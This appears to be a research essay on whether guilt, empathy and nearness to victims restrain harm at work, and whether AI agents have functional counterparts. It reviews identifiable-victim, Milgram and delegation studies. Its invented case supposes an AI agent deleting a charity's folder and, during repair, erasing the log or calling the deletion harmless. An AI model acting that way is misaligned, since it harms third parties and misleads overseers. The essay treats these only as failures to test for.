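# Guilt, empathy and nearness to victims as restraints on harm at work, and whether AI agents have a counterpart

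## What the restraints are and what would count as a counterpart

People at work can often finish a job faster or more cheaply by harming someone outside it, and they often hold back, even when no rule forbids the harm and nobody would find out. Law, supervision and the fear of losing their job explain some of this restraint. Much of the rest seems to come from picturing the victim, living near them, sharing some of their pain, and expecting to feel guilty. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, software systems that rarely have contact with the people their actions affect. It is a fairly new and unsettled question whether anything inside these systems restrains them as guilt or empathy restrains an employee.

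### The shared folder

In an invented case, a manager at a firm that runs computer systems for other organisations asks an operations employee to free two terabytes of storage by the end of the day. She sorts the shared drive by size and age and finds a 300-gigabyte folder that nobody has changed for fourteen months. It belongs to another team, which looks after a small charity that cooks meals for people who cannot leave home. The charity's volunteers open the folder every morning to read route maps and the allergen sheet for the day's recipe, but they almost never edit it, so its modification date makes it look abandoned. If she deletes it, the firm's system will keep a recoverable copy for seven days.

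The employee has much more than the date to judge by. She recognises the charity's initials in the folder's name. She may remember the coordinator who came in for a training day. The team that owns the folder sits one floor up. If a volunteer hands the wrong meal to someone with a nut allergy, she will hear about it, and she can imagine that in advance.

The same task could be given to an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. At each step the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. It acts through tool calls, structured commands that a surrounding program carries out, such as listing the contents of a drive or deleting a folder. The results come back as text. Here, the agent would see a line with a file path, a size in bytes,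 a date of last change and the owner's account number. It could also open a log, where software records events, and find that one account has read the folder shortly before seven every morning.

So both versions contain evidence that somebody depends on the folder, and the log is arguably better evidence than a memory and a set of initials. But the agent has to open the log and infer that an account number belongs to a volunteer with a van.

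### Victims, nearness and feelings

In both versions the firm is the principal, meaning the employer, client or user on whose behalf an employee or agent acts. The charity and the people it feeds are third parties, meaning that the action affects them but they are not taking it and it is not taken on their behalf. The charity is a paying client of another team at the firm, but nobody is clearing the drive for the charity.

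A victim is identifiable when it is already settled which particular person will be harmed, whether or not anyone has a name or a photograph. The charity's coordinator, whose files would vanish, is therefore as identifiable to the agent as to the employee. A manager might instead cut back the backups for all two hundred of the firm's clients, knowing that one of them will probably lose files within the year. That victim is not identifiable, because it is not yet settled which client it will be.

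Proximity is nearness to the victim. It may be physical (the charity's kitchen is across the road), social (the employee's neighbour volunteers there) or psychological (she finds the people it feeds easy to imagine, wherever they live). Researchers have used the word for different things. Morris and McDonald (2013), in *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments*, varied proximity by moving a case of chemical dumping from the reader's own area to a distant place. Jordan, Diermeier and Galinsky (2012), in *The Strategic Samaritan*, varied whether a company's managers handed out disaster relief in person or posted it, and asked onlookers what they thought of the company. A result about one kind of proximity may not hold for another. The physical sense has no obvious application to an AI agent, since it would make no difference if the data centre running it stood next door to the kitchen.

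Empathy is sharing another person's feeling (affective empathy) or understanding it (cognitive empathy). Empathic concern is caring about the other person's welfare. It differs from personal distress, and someone can feel either without the other. An employee who is only distressed by the thought of a hungry pensioner can relieve the distress by thinking about something else, while one who is concerned for the pensioner still wants the pensioner to get a meal.

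Guilt is a bad feeling about a particular thing one did, and it tends to prompt people to make amends. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* describes it as the response of people who believe they have broken a moral standard or hurt someone, intentionally or not. Most researchers distinguish guilt, the feeling that "I did a bad thing", from shame, the feeling that "I am a bad person". Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, disagree with this distinction because a person can feel guilty of being a coward, or ashamed of one specific defect. On their account, guilt is about responsibility for harm and shame is about falling short of the person one wants to be. After the deletion, the employee might feel guilty that forty people went without lunch, and ashamed that someone with her experience had not checked. Their account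 is more useful for studying restraint because it ties guilt to the harm.

Guilt does not always lead to amends, or shame to hiding. Miceli and Castelfranchi point out that guilt produces amends only if people consciously recognise their responsibility. Otherwise they may deny that they meant the harm, play down the damage or disparage the victim. Shame can also prompt repair. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* cites work in which shame about one's own group, like guilt about it, went with support for reparations to the people the group had wronged, although the shame worked through a wish to manage the group's reputation.

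Anticipated guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel if she goes ahead, can also stop her from acting. *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* likewise distinguishes between moral emotions in general that follow from behaviour and those that people anticipate while they are still deciding.

### Jones's model of moral intensity

None of this explains why one decision weighs more heavily than another. In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones argued that existing models of ethical decision making at work could not explain it either. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018) recounts his objection that the models covered the person and the organisation, and so could not be used to distinguish releasing a dangerous product from pilfering office supplies. Jones added a property of the issue itself, moral intensity, which he defined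 as "the extent of issue-related moral imperative in a situation". It has six components.

| Component | Meaning | In the folder case | Concerns the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Total harm to victims, or total benefit to beneficiaries | Missed meals, lost records, possibly an allergic reaction | Yes |
| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is good or bad | Wide agreement against deleting files a client is using | No |
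| Probability of effect | How likely the act is to happen and to have the expected consequences | High, unless the volunteers keep their own copies | Partly |
| Temporal immediacy | Time between the act and its consequences | Tomorrow's delivery round | Partly |
| Proximity | Social, psychological or physical nearness to the victim | One floor and one acquaintance away for the employee | Yes |
| Concentration of effect | How far the harm falls on only a few people | One charity bears nearly all of it | Yes |

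The last column is an inference from the definitions. Magnitude, proximity and concentration apply only if somebody suffers. Probability and immediacy describe whether and when the harm occurs, and social consensus concerns the views of people other than the victim. Proximity is the component closest to the restraints discussed here, though Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, found it only weakly connected with ethical decisions across 125 empirical papers.

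Jones treated the six as facts about the issue, but Morris and McDonald argued that people have limited capacity to process information and take it in selectively, so their decisions depend on the intensity they perceive. The students they questioned did often see a scenario's intensity differently from the way the researchers had written it. Deleting the folder does the charity the same damage whether an employee or an AI agent gives the command, so on Jones's reading most of the table is identical for both. If perception is what counts, the two may face very different decisions, because a path and a byte count convey almost none of the intensity.

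### The chain of restraint

Jones linked his components to a sequence that the psychologist James Rest set out in 1986. Moores and colleagues describe its parts as sensitivity (recognising a moral problem and how the harm would come about), judgement (deciding which action is most justifiable), motivation (committing to that action) and character (carrying it out and persisting). Business researchers usually call them recognition, judgement, intention and behaviour.

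Feeling has no step of its own in that sequence. Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, fault the family of models built on Rest for leaving out emotion and intuition. The sequence also stops at the act, whereas guilt does part of its work afterwards. A chain suited to victim-based restraint therefore needs somewhat different links:

1. Noticing that someone is affected. The employee recognises the initials on the folder.
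2. Representing the harm. She works out that volunteers will arrive tomorrow and find no routes and no allergen sheet.
3. A feeling, or an expected feeling. She is concerned for the people on the round, or knows how she would feel on hearing that one of them was in hospital.
4. Holding back. She leaves the folder alone, or goes upstairs and asks.
5. Repair if harm is done. Had she deleted it, she would restore the copy and ring the charity.

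The chain can break at any link. An employee who never reads the folder's name fails at noticing. Another knows exactly what will happen, but breaks the link between the harm and the feeling by telling herself that the other team should have labelled its files. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, meaning ways of thinking that let people do harm without blaming themselves.

The order of the steps is open to dispute. Rhim and colleagues describe, alongside Rest's view, an intuitionist one in which people make a moral judgement quickly and with feeling, then reason to justify it. The employee may flinch at the initials before she has worked out anything about volunteers. Moores and colleagues found that moral recognition was no longer significant once they accounted for moral intensity, which suggests that noticing and judging may not be fully separate stages. It is safer to treat the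 five steps as functions that something has to perform, in no fixed order.

### Four tests for a functional counterpart

A functional counterpart is a state in an AI system that plays the role of a moral emotion, whether or not the system feels anything. A permission setting that blocked the deletion would also protect the charity, but it would not count as a counterpart because it is external to the agent. The obvious candidates are emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. The chain provides four tests for any candidate, called tracking, timing, restraint and repair.

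One test is whether an internal state *tracks* whom the act would harm and how badly. An experimenter could write many versions of the folder and read the model's internal activity on each. The design could follow Morris and McDonald, who wrote four versions of each of their business scenarios, setting two of Jones's components high or low in every combination. The state should be stronger for a folder of allergen sheets in daily use than for one of old desktop wallpapers, and it should differ between a loss to the charity and a loss to the firm. It should not rise merely because the word "charity" appears in the name of an empty folder.

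To count as a counterpart, the state must arise before the act. If an agent is about to delete a folder, its last chance to hold back comes just before it issues the tool call. Language models readily apologize once somebody complains, but an apology at that point is no evidence of restraint. Internal activity that appears only after the deletion might resemble guilt, but it could not have prevented the deletion, as anticipated guilt can.

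*Restraint.* The state must lower the chance of harm when nothing else changes. The instruction, the files and the permissions all have to stay the same, because an agent may spare the folder only because its instructions forbid deletion or because something in the text suggests that it is in a test. Researchers can add a vector to a model's internal activity, a technique called steering, then run the identical task hundreds of times and count the deletions, which they cannot do with an employee. Without such an intervention, they could not tell whether the state helps cause restraint or only accompanies it. If strengthening the state makes the agent refuse to delete anything, including duplicates that nobody needs, the state is general timidity rather than a specific restraint on harm.

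One test is whether the state prompts repair afterwards. Within the seven days, the agent would have to restore the folder and tell the team that owns it, without being asked. Erasing the log entry or reporting the deletion as harmless would count against it, much as denying or playing down the harm counts against a guilty person. A practical obstacle is that guilt can stay with an employee overnight, while an agent's record of the deletion lasts only as long as it remains in the context window or in a file the agent reads again, and a new session may begin with neither.

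The restraint test has a precedent in research on what language models represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies to emotion four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for treating an internal state as a genuine representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, which requires that the state play its characteristic role in the model's output. Use has the strongest support, because altering emotion representations alters behaviour. Accuracy has no direct analogue, because emotions are fitting or unfitting rather than true or false, and whether an emotion is fitting is a normative question. The tracking test avoids part of this difficulty because whether a state rises with the number of people who would go unfed is a factual question, even if how much guilt would be fitting is open to argument.

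Some psychologists would call the four tests too easy. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) responds to Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who had attributed "functional emotions" to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in a context-sensitive way, and reorganising processing in response by shifting attention, the speed of decisions and the readiness to act. They suspect that a consistent internal pattern for an emotion is only a learned concept of that emotion. The suspicion is reasonable, so the tracking test should include a control in which the model summarises a novel about remorse. A candidate for guilt that is just as active during that task has not been tracking harm to anyone.

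Goldenberg and Gross's other objection, that a language model shows no narrowing of attention, is less convincing as it stands. They base it largely on the fixed structure of the model's computation. But the weight such a model gives to each part of its input changes with the input, so researchers would have to measure whether an emotion-like state shifts that weighting. A weaker standard may also be enough for the charity, because its files are safe if the state reliably stops the deletion, whether or not anything like human attention has narrowed.

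Passing all four tests would not show that the agent feels anything. Zare distinguishes what a state is like for the system from what causal role it plays, and interventions and behaviour are evidence only about the causal role. An internal feature can change what a model does without any accompanying experience. Goldenberg and Gross are strict about function, but they do not require conscious feeling either.

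## Identifiable victims

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas. He expected people to swamp the post office with small change for her. If they heard instead that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, he expected few to weep or reach for their chequebooks, even though the tax could easily save more people than the operation.

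The patients, like the firm's two hundred clients with their thinner backups, are statistical victims, meaning that some of them will be harmed but nobody can yet say which. People are more willing to help a particular person than a statistical victim, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Schelling thought the difference was emotional. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) quotes him as writing that a particular death invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is statistical.

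If he was right, an employee should also be more reluctant to harm a particular person than a statistical one. But most of the experiments measure donations, and declining to give money to a sick child is different from taking money from her.

### A recipient known only by a number

Small and Loewenstein list four differences between Schelling's girl and the hospital patients that might matter. She is more vivid. She is certain to die without the operation, whereas each patient runs a small risk. Her misfortune has already happened, which brings blame and responsibility to mind. She is also the whole of her group, while the extra deaths are a tiny share of the population of Massachusetts. Earlier research gave the most support to this last difference, finding that people are far more disturbed by a disease that kills 100 people out of 100 than by one that kills 100 people across a country.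 An experimenter who shows some donors a photograph and others a page of statistics changes several of these things at once, and so cannot tell which one made the difference.

Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by fixing who the victim was without revealing anything about them. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then had half of them draw a card that made them lose it. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one of the losers. In one condition, the student drew the loser's number from a bag and then decided how much to give. In the other, the student decided first and drew the number afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was, so both groups knew equally little about the person they were helping.

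Students who had already drawn the number gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 from those who had yet to draw it. About the same proportion of each group gave something, but 46% of the first group gave away half or more, compared with 19% of the second. The comparison included only 76 students, and Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions to a condition, so anything peculiar to one session could have affected several people's gifts.

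They then tested the idea outside the laboratory. They paid 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. The letter described four families. In half the letters the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other half it had yet to choose. Neither version named the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not. In the first group 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

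The descriptions were identical, so vividness cannot explain these results, and neither can the size of the group. This test therefore isolates identifiability better than the others. It is also the closest to the shared folder, where the account number in the log identifies one user but reveals nothing else about them. But relative to how much people's gifts varied, the difference in the field was less than half as large as in the laboratory, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

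### Giving to a named child

Later researchers mostly used a stronger treatment, in which the donor sees a name or a face. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 Israeli undergraduates how much they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000. Some read that the drug would save one sick child, and others that the same sum would save eight. Some students also learned the children's ages, some their ages and names, and some saw photographs as well.

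Students pledged an average of 84 shekels to save a single child when they were given the child's name, age and photograph, and 47 shekels when they were given none of these. For the group of eight, the details made almost no difference (43 shekels with them and 44 without). So students who had seen the photographs pledged about half as much to save eight children as to save one of the same eight. A second experiment with 112 students found the same pattern. In a third, 78 students could give real money, and those who saw one child gave 6.37 shekels on average, while those who saw all eight gave 3.22.

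Kogut and Ritov also found that students who read about a single identified child reported more distress, and that more distressed students tended to give more. Ratings of sympathy and compassion barely differed between conditions and did not predict giving. This slightly weakens the case that seeing a victim's face produces concern for the victim, because a distressed person can also get relief by looking away. But Kogut and Ritov note that social norms may push everyone to claim compassion, which would hide real differences, and they leave open whether the students were distressed for the child or for themselves.

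Sympathy for an identifiable victim may weaken when people think about it. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 and asked them to donate to relieve hunger in Africa. One version of the letter described and pictured Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Another gave statistics, such as three million children short of food in Malawi. Donations averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. When people first read a short note explaining that donors react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, the average for Rokia fell to $1.36, while the average for the statistical victims hardly changed ($1.26).

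Printing the statistics beside Rokia's picture had a similar effect in another of their experiments, cutting the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. People who had just done arithmetic, such as calculating how far an object travels in 360 seconds, gave Rokia about half as much as people who had just written down their feelings about words like "baby". Neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

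If calculation also weakened people's restraint about causing harm, that would be a problem for workplaces, since much office work involves the kind of calculation that made donors less generous to Rokia. An analyst comparing storage costs for two hundred clients is in a similar position to the donors who did sums before deciding what to give. However, the evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings were more closely related to how much they gave.

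### The replications

These experiments were small by current standards, and when other researchers pooled or repeated them, the effect mostly disappeared. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifiability and helping, which would mean that identifiability accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was most reliable in a narrow set of cases, such as appeals for money with a photograph of one poor child.

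Even that may overstate the effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, note that the three studies in the pool with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. They also report a reanalysis of the same pool by Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, which found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated the correlation at .002 and calculated that the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

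Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, worked on replications of both classic experiments. Majumder and colleagues, including Feldman, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. They publicly registered their plan before collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. People offered no more for a single child with a name and photograph than for one without. The original study had also found that identification affected pledges for one child but not for eight. That pattern accounted for about 6% of the variation in pledges in the original and none in the replication.

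Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their study differed from the original in several ways. Their participants could pledge only whole dollars from $0 to $5, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. The average pledge was about $3 in every condition, and many people offered the full $5, which left less room for a photograph to raise the amount. The photographs were also slightly distorted. The limited range of pledges is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because people still offered less for children described as Russian than for children described as American.

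Maier and colleagues ran their own new version of the Rokia experiment. *Sympathy and callousness*, the original study's page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only recorded replication attempt and marks it as failed. Identifiability explained none of the variation in giving, and the margin of error extended only to 0.3%.

Neither replication repeated Small and Loewenstein's test with the numbers in the bag. In Kogut and Ritov's story, the child without a name is already ill in a medical centre. Because it is settled who will die, that child is as identifiable, in the sense used here, as the child with the photograph. That replication failed to support the claim that personal details increase giving. The Rokia comparison did not isolate whether the victim had been settled either, because Rokia differed from the statistical victims in vividness, number and much else.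 The narrower claim, that it matters whether the victim has been settled, has therefore not been directly contradicted, but it rests on two modest experiments from the same period as the ones that failed to replicate.

### Cheating, withholding and bad advice

Fewer researchers have asked whether identifiability protects people from harm. Yam and Reynolds (2016) ran three experiments on this question in *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior*. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims than from identifiable ones. They also split a payment less fairly with an anonymous partner and cheated an anonymous person more. Cheating is plainly harm, while withholding a product is a failure to rescue and so falls between helping and harming.

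In all three experiments, anticipated guilt fully mediated the effect. Once Yam and Reynolds accounted for how guilty people expected to feel, anonymity made no separate difference to their behaviour. This fits the idea that people hold back from harming a particular person because they expect to feel bad about it. But the mediation analysis relies on a correlation between expected guilt and behaviour, which could also arise if people who have decided to cheat play down how guilty they expect to feel.

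Sah and Loewenstein (2011), in *More Affected = More Neglected*, studied advice from people with a conflict of interest, which is closer to ordinary office work. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots, 455 of them filled, and told another participant, the estimator, how many were filled. The estimator could see only nine of the dots and would win a $5 voucher for an answer within ten of the truth. Advisers with a conflict won $5 if the estimator guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least about 100 too high. The estimator did not know about this conflict. In this report's terms, the estimator is more like a client than a third party, so the experiment is about betraying someone who relies on the adviser.

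In the first experiment, with 171 people from Pittsburgh, some advisers learned the estimator's first name and age. The others read only about "the estimator", in wording that implied this person had not yet been chosen. Advisers with a conflict reported an average of 523 filled dots to a named estimator and 573 to an unnamed one. Without a conflict, the averages were 473 and 481. Naming the estimator seems to have removed a good part of the exaggeration, but the difference between its effect with a conflict and without one was not statistically significant (p = .23).

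In the second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein gave all 160 student advisers a conflict of interest and varied the number of estimators. Afterwards they asked each adviser for their own best estimate, which no estimator would see, and paid extra for accuracy.

| Whom the adviser advised | Average advice (truth: 455) | Adviser's own estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unidentified | 573 | 492 |
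| One person, identified | 496 | 451 |
| Five people, unidentified | 588 | 501 |
| Five people, identified | 592 | 516 |

Advisers exaggerated much less when they advised one identified person than in the other three conditions. Giving names and ages for all five recipients made no difference, although bad advice could cost five people a voucher instead of one. Advisers in those three conditions also overestimated the number of dots in private, when they had a reason to be accurate. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that these advisers were partly unaware of their own bias, though the advisers may simply have stuck to a number they had already given.

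The advisers' ratings of their own advice were almost the reverse of its actual accuracy. Those with one identified recipient gave the most accurate advice and rated it worst. Sah and Loewenstein suggest guilt as one possible reason. A similar pattern appeared in the first experiment, and they say they thought of this explanation for it only after seeing the results. If guilt is the reason, identifiability helps at the first link of the chain as well as the third, because an adviser who can picture the recipient is more likely to notice that the advice is bad.

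Advisers with one identified recipient also reported more empathy, which statistically accounted for their better advice. But they were asked about empathy after giving the advice, so those who had just been honest may have concluded from this that they cared. The central result is also fragile, since the combined effect of having one recipient and identifying them was barely significant (p = .048) and missed the usual threshold (p = .07) when Sah and Loewenstein did not adjust for the advisers' race.

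Kogut and Ritov cite a manuscript in which Tenbrunsel, Diekmann and Naquin found that people were more willing to misrepresent things to a group than to one person. They also cite a study by Redelmeier and Tversky, in which doctors considering one patient were more likely to order an extra test and to spend time on a direct assessment than doctors considering a group of such patients. The doctors considering one patient were also more likely to avoid raising some troubling issues, so attention to the individual is not purely beneficial.

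### How onlookers judge harm to nameless people

An employee who feels little guilt may still hold back because colleagues would be appalled. This restraint also seems to weaken when the victim is nameless. *Nameless Harmless = Blameless*, by Gino, Shu and Bazerman, reports five laboratory studies in which people judged the same behaviour as more unethical, and were willing to punish it more, when its victims were identifiable. They also judged it more harshly when it turned out badly. Gino and colleagues argue that neither the victim's identifiability nor the outcome should matter if the person judging knows only what the wrongdoer knew.

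Sah and Loewenstein describe experiments by Nordgren and Morris McDonnell in which people recommended less punishment for a crime with more victims. People who heard of three victims could describe a typical victim better than people who heard of thirty. Adding a picture of one victim to the case with more victims raised the recommended punishment to the level for the case with fewer.

A fraud in American industry shows how the two weaknesses might combine. In Ethical Systems' *Why It's Important to Know Who the Victims of Corruption Are*, Jeffrey Kaplan describes a 1980s scandal over specialty pipe for power plants. Distributors resold the pipe at inflated prices and received part of the excess as kickbacks. Fabricators and engineering firms passed the cost on to the final buyers, typically energy utilities, whom the people running the scheme generally did not know. Some participants joked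 that with so many layers anyone could be a victim, even themselves, and concluded that nobody was. By some accounts the practice lasted about forty years, although it was widely known in the industry.

Kaplan, a compliance lawyer, thinks the distance from the victims helped otherwise law-abiding people feel comfortable. That is plausible, but the participants were also making money and had little reason to expect trouble from others doing the same. We cannot separate these causes in a case like this, so the main evidence still comes from the experiments.

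### How much doubt carries over to harm

The failed replications are a good reason to distrust the results for harm, because the two sets of studies use similar manipulations, offer similar explanations in terms of feeling, and both include several studies that Loewenstein co-wrote. Sah and Loewenstein had about 40 people in each condition. If the true difference between a named and an unnamed recipient were small, a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual answers vary), an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in seven. The observed difference would also have to be more than twice as large as the true one to count as significant. Positive results from such experiments are therefore likely to exaggerate the effect, even when it exists.

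One reason not to carry the doubt over in full is that the manipulations differ. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiment, the named estimator had already been determined and the unnamed one had not, a difference that the large replications left out. But because the estimators also differed in whether they were named, nobody can tell from the results which difference mattered.

The better reason is responsibility. Someone who keeps the $5 did not make the child ill, and may feel no guilt whether or not there is a photograph. An adviser who inflates the number causes the estimator's loss. Miceli and Castelfranchi tie guilt to responsibility for harm, so the adviser has more guilt to anticipate, and a particular victim may make it harder to ignore. Yam and Reynolds's results fit this argument, but it is theoretical, and the experiments described here did not compare helping and harming within one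 design.

It seems more likely than not that people are somewhat less willing to harm a particular person than a statistical one, but the effect is probably considerably smaller than these experiments suggest. There is much less reason to think that adding a name or photograph would restrain an employee who already knows that a particular client will lose their files.

A better test could have advisers with a conflict of interest draw the recipient's number from a bag either just before or just after giving their advice, with no names used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need about 400 advisers in each condition, roughly ten times as many as Sah and Loewenstein had.

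## Physical distance and intermediaries

The operations employee may know whose files she is about to delete and still be far from the charity's kitchen. She could delete the folder and never hear from the volunteers, or tell a contractor to clear the drive and never touch the folder herself. Distance and intermediaries both seem to weaken restraint, but distance rarely changes by itself, because people who are far from a victim usually also see and hear less of what happens to them.

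### Milgram's four conditions

The best-known evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who ran a series of studies from August 1961 to May 1962, most of them at Yale University. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes the procedure. Each participant acted as a "teacher" and punished a "learner" for mistakes in a word-recall task with what appeared to be electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. An experimenter told the teacher to carry on, and researchers count participants as obedient if they went up to 450 volts.

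In four of the conditions, Milgram brought the learner progressively closer. The counts below come from *Meta-Milgram* by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), who checked them against the handwritten data sheets in Yale's archive. The detail about the wall comes from Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

| Condition | Where the learner was | What reached the teacher | Went to 450 volts |
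|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Next room | Pounding on the wall at 300 volts, then silence | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice | Next room | Cries and protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | Close behind the teacher | Sight and sound | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch | Beside the teacher | Sight, sound and physical contact | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The difference between the remote and touch conditions is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences between successive conditions are less certain. Obedience fell by 22.5 percentage points when the learner moved from the next room into the same room, but with only forty people in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be between about 1 and 44 points. Four fewer people obeyed in the touch condition than in the same-room condition.

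The conditions also differed in more than distance. In the same-room condition, teachers could see the learner as well as hear him, and he could see them. In the touch condition, they had to hold his hand against a metal plate, so they were using their own bodies to hurt him. Some of the extra refusals may have been objections to holding his hand down rather than to being near him.

The first step, from a few thumps on the wall to screams, is the cleanest comparison because the learner stayed in the next room and only the sound changed. Obedience barely changed. Distance may still work by cutting off information about the victim, because even the remote condition was not silent. In a pilot study where teachers heard nothing from the learner, obedience was 100% according to Macmillan's table, and Scientific American reports that almost every teacher went to 450 volts. If the pilot is a fair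 comparison, the thumps were enough to make about a third of people stop, and screams made hardly any more stop. Milgram ran the pilot while still developing the procedure, though, so it is weaker evidence than the main series.

### The pooled analysis and the archives

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's 23 conditions, covering 740 people, of whom 43.6% went to 450 volts. They coded each condition on 14 properties and estimated how each property related to obedience, holding the others constant. People obeyed less when the learner was closer. However, this result adds little to the original comparison, because the remote, same-room and touch distances each occurred in only one condition of forty people. In all the other conditions, the teacher could hear the learner in the next room, as in the voice condition.

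Those other conditions are more useful, because obedience varied enormously while the physical distance stayed the same:

- When the participant read out the word pairs and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end.
- When the learner was the participant's friend or relative, 3 of 20 did.
- When participants chose the shock level themselves, without direction from the experimenter, 1 of 40 went to the maximum.

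The last of these results changes how we should read the whole series. Having the victim behind a wall made people less able or less willing to resist someone who told them to give him dangerous shocks, but it did not make them willing to do so without being told to. The experimenter's distance mattered too. In the conditions where he left the room, 33% obeyed, compared with 46% in the others. So people may give more weight to whoever is near them, whether that is the victim or the boss.

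In three conditions the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, and this had no detectable effect on obedience once Haslam and colleagues accounted for the other properties. This fits poorly with the view that information about the victim is what matters, although the standard script already included some worries about his heart, so the extra mention may have told participants little. Still, learning that a victim is vulnerable seems to be very different from sitting beside him.

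Critics who studied the archives have raised doubts about the procedure. Haslam and colleagues, one of whom is among these critics, note that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts he was supposed to use, and that many participants were sceptical about the set-up. The pooled analysis did not include this scepticism, which could matter a great deal here. A teacher who only hears a voice through a wall may find it easier to suspect a recording than one who is holding the man's hand, so disbelief could account for some of the apparent effect of distance.

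Russell's historical account, summarised in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, suggests that Milgram kept adjusting his procedure until it produced high rates of compliance. This is a good reason not to treat the 65% figure as a fact about human nature. It weakens the comparison between conditions less, provided he ran them all in much the same way. But Milgram did not assign people to conditions at random, which is why Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority* describes his work as a set of demonstrations rather than experiments. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram compared studies he had run at different times, and that the ones at issue included only men. Grzyb and his colleagues proposed varying the spatial arrangement within a single experiment instead.

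Macmillan cites Nicholson and Perry, who concluded from Milgram's archived records that participants were more distressed and less extensively debriefed than he had claimed. If so, many of the people who continued were probably not indifferent to the learner but carried on anyway, which is a failure at the fourth link of the chain rather than the third.

### Evidence from workplaces

People may obey an employer's instructions about as readily as a scientist's. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites research in which people obeyed just as often when the experimenter presented the task as a commercial marketing test rather than science. But few employers ask anyone to give a stranger electric shocks, and the evidence from ordinary business decisions is of a different kind.

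Business researchers often divide the causes of unethical choices into the person ("bad apples"), the moral issue ("bad cases") and the organisation ("bad barrels"). More than thirty years of studies suggest that all three contribute. Jones's moral intensity is a property of the issue, and people generally report that they would behave better when an issue is more intense. Kusyk and Schwartz found only a weak connection for proximity.

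Most of this research uses written scenarios, such as Morris and McDonald's case of chemical dumping. People's answers are a poor guide to what they would do if a bonus were at stake, and a word like "nearby" conveys little of what it is like to live beside the dump.

The weakness of these scenarios is also useful, because the reader learns the same facts about the harm whether the dump is near or far, and only the distance changes. If distance itself had a strong effect, the scenarios should show it, but they show only a slight one. The result would be more convincing if the participants had been making real decisions.

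### Hiring someone else to do it

Milgram's participants were most obedient when another person pressed the switch. Managers in ordinary organisations can also arrange for someone else to carry out a harmful act. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

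A principal in this position never has to tell an agent to give the recipient nothing, because the principal can hire agents who give little and drop those who are generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises the result by reporting that principals tended to choose the agents who would donate least. Each side can hold the other responsible, since the principal can think of this as picking a good agent and the agent can think of it as doing what the principal wants.

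The intermediary therefore has some of the same effect as distance, although the recipient is no farther away and the principal knows just as much about them. But the experiments concern sharing rather than harm, so they leave the same doubt as the donation studies.

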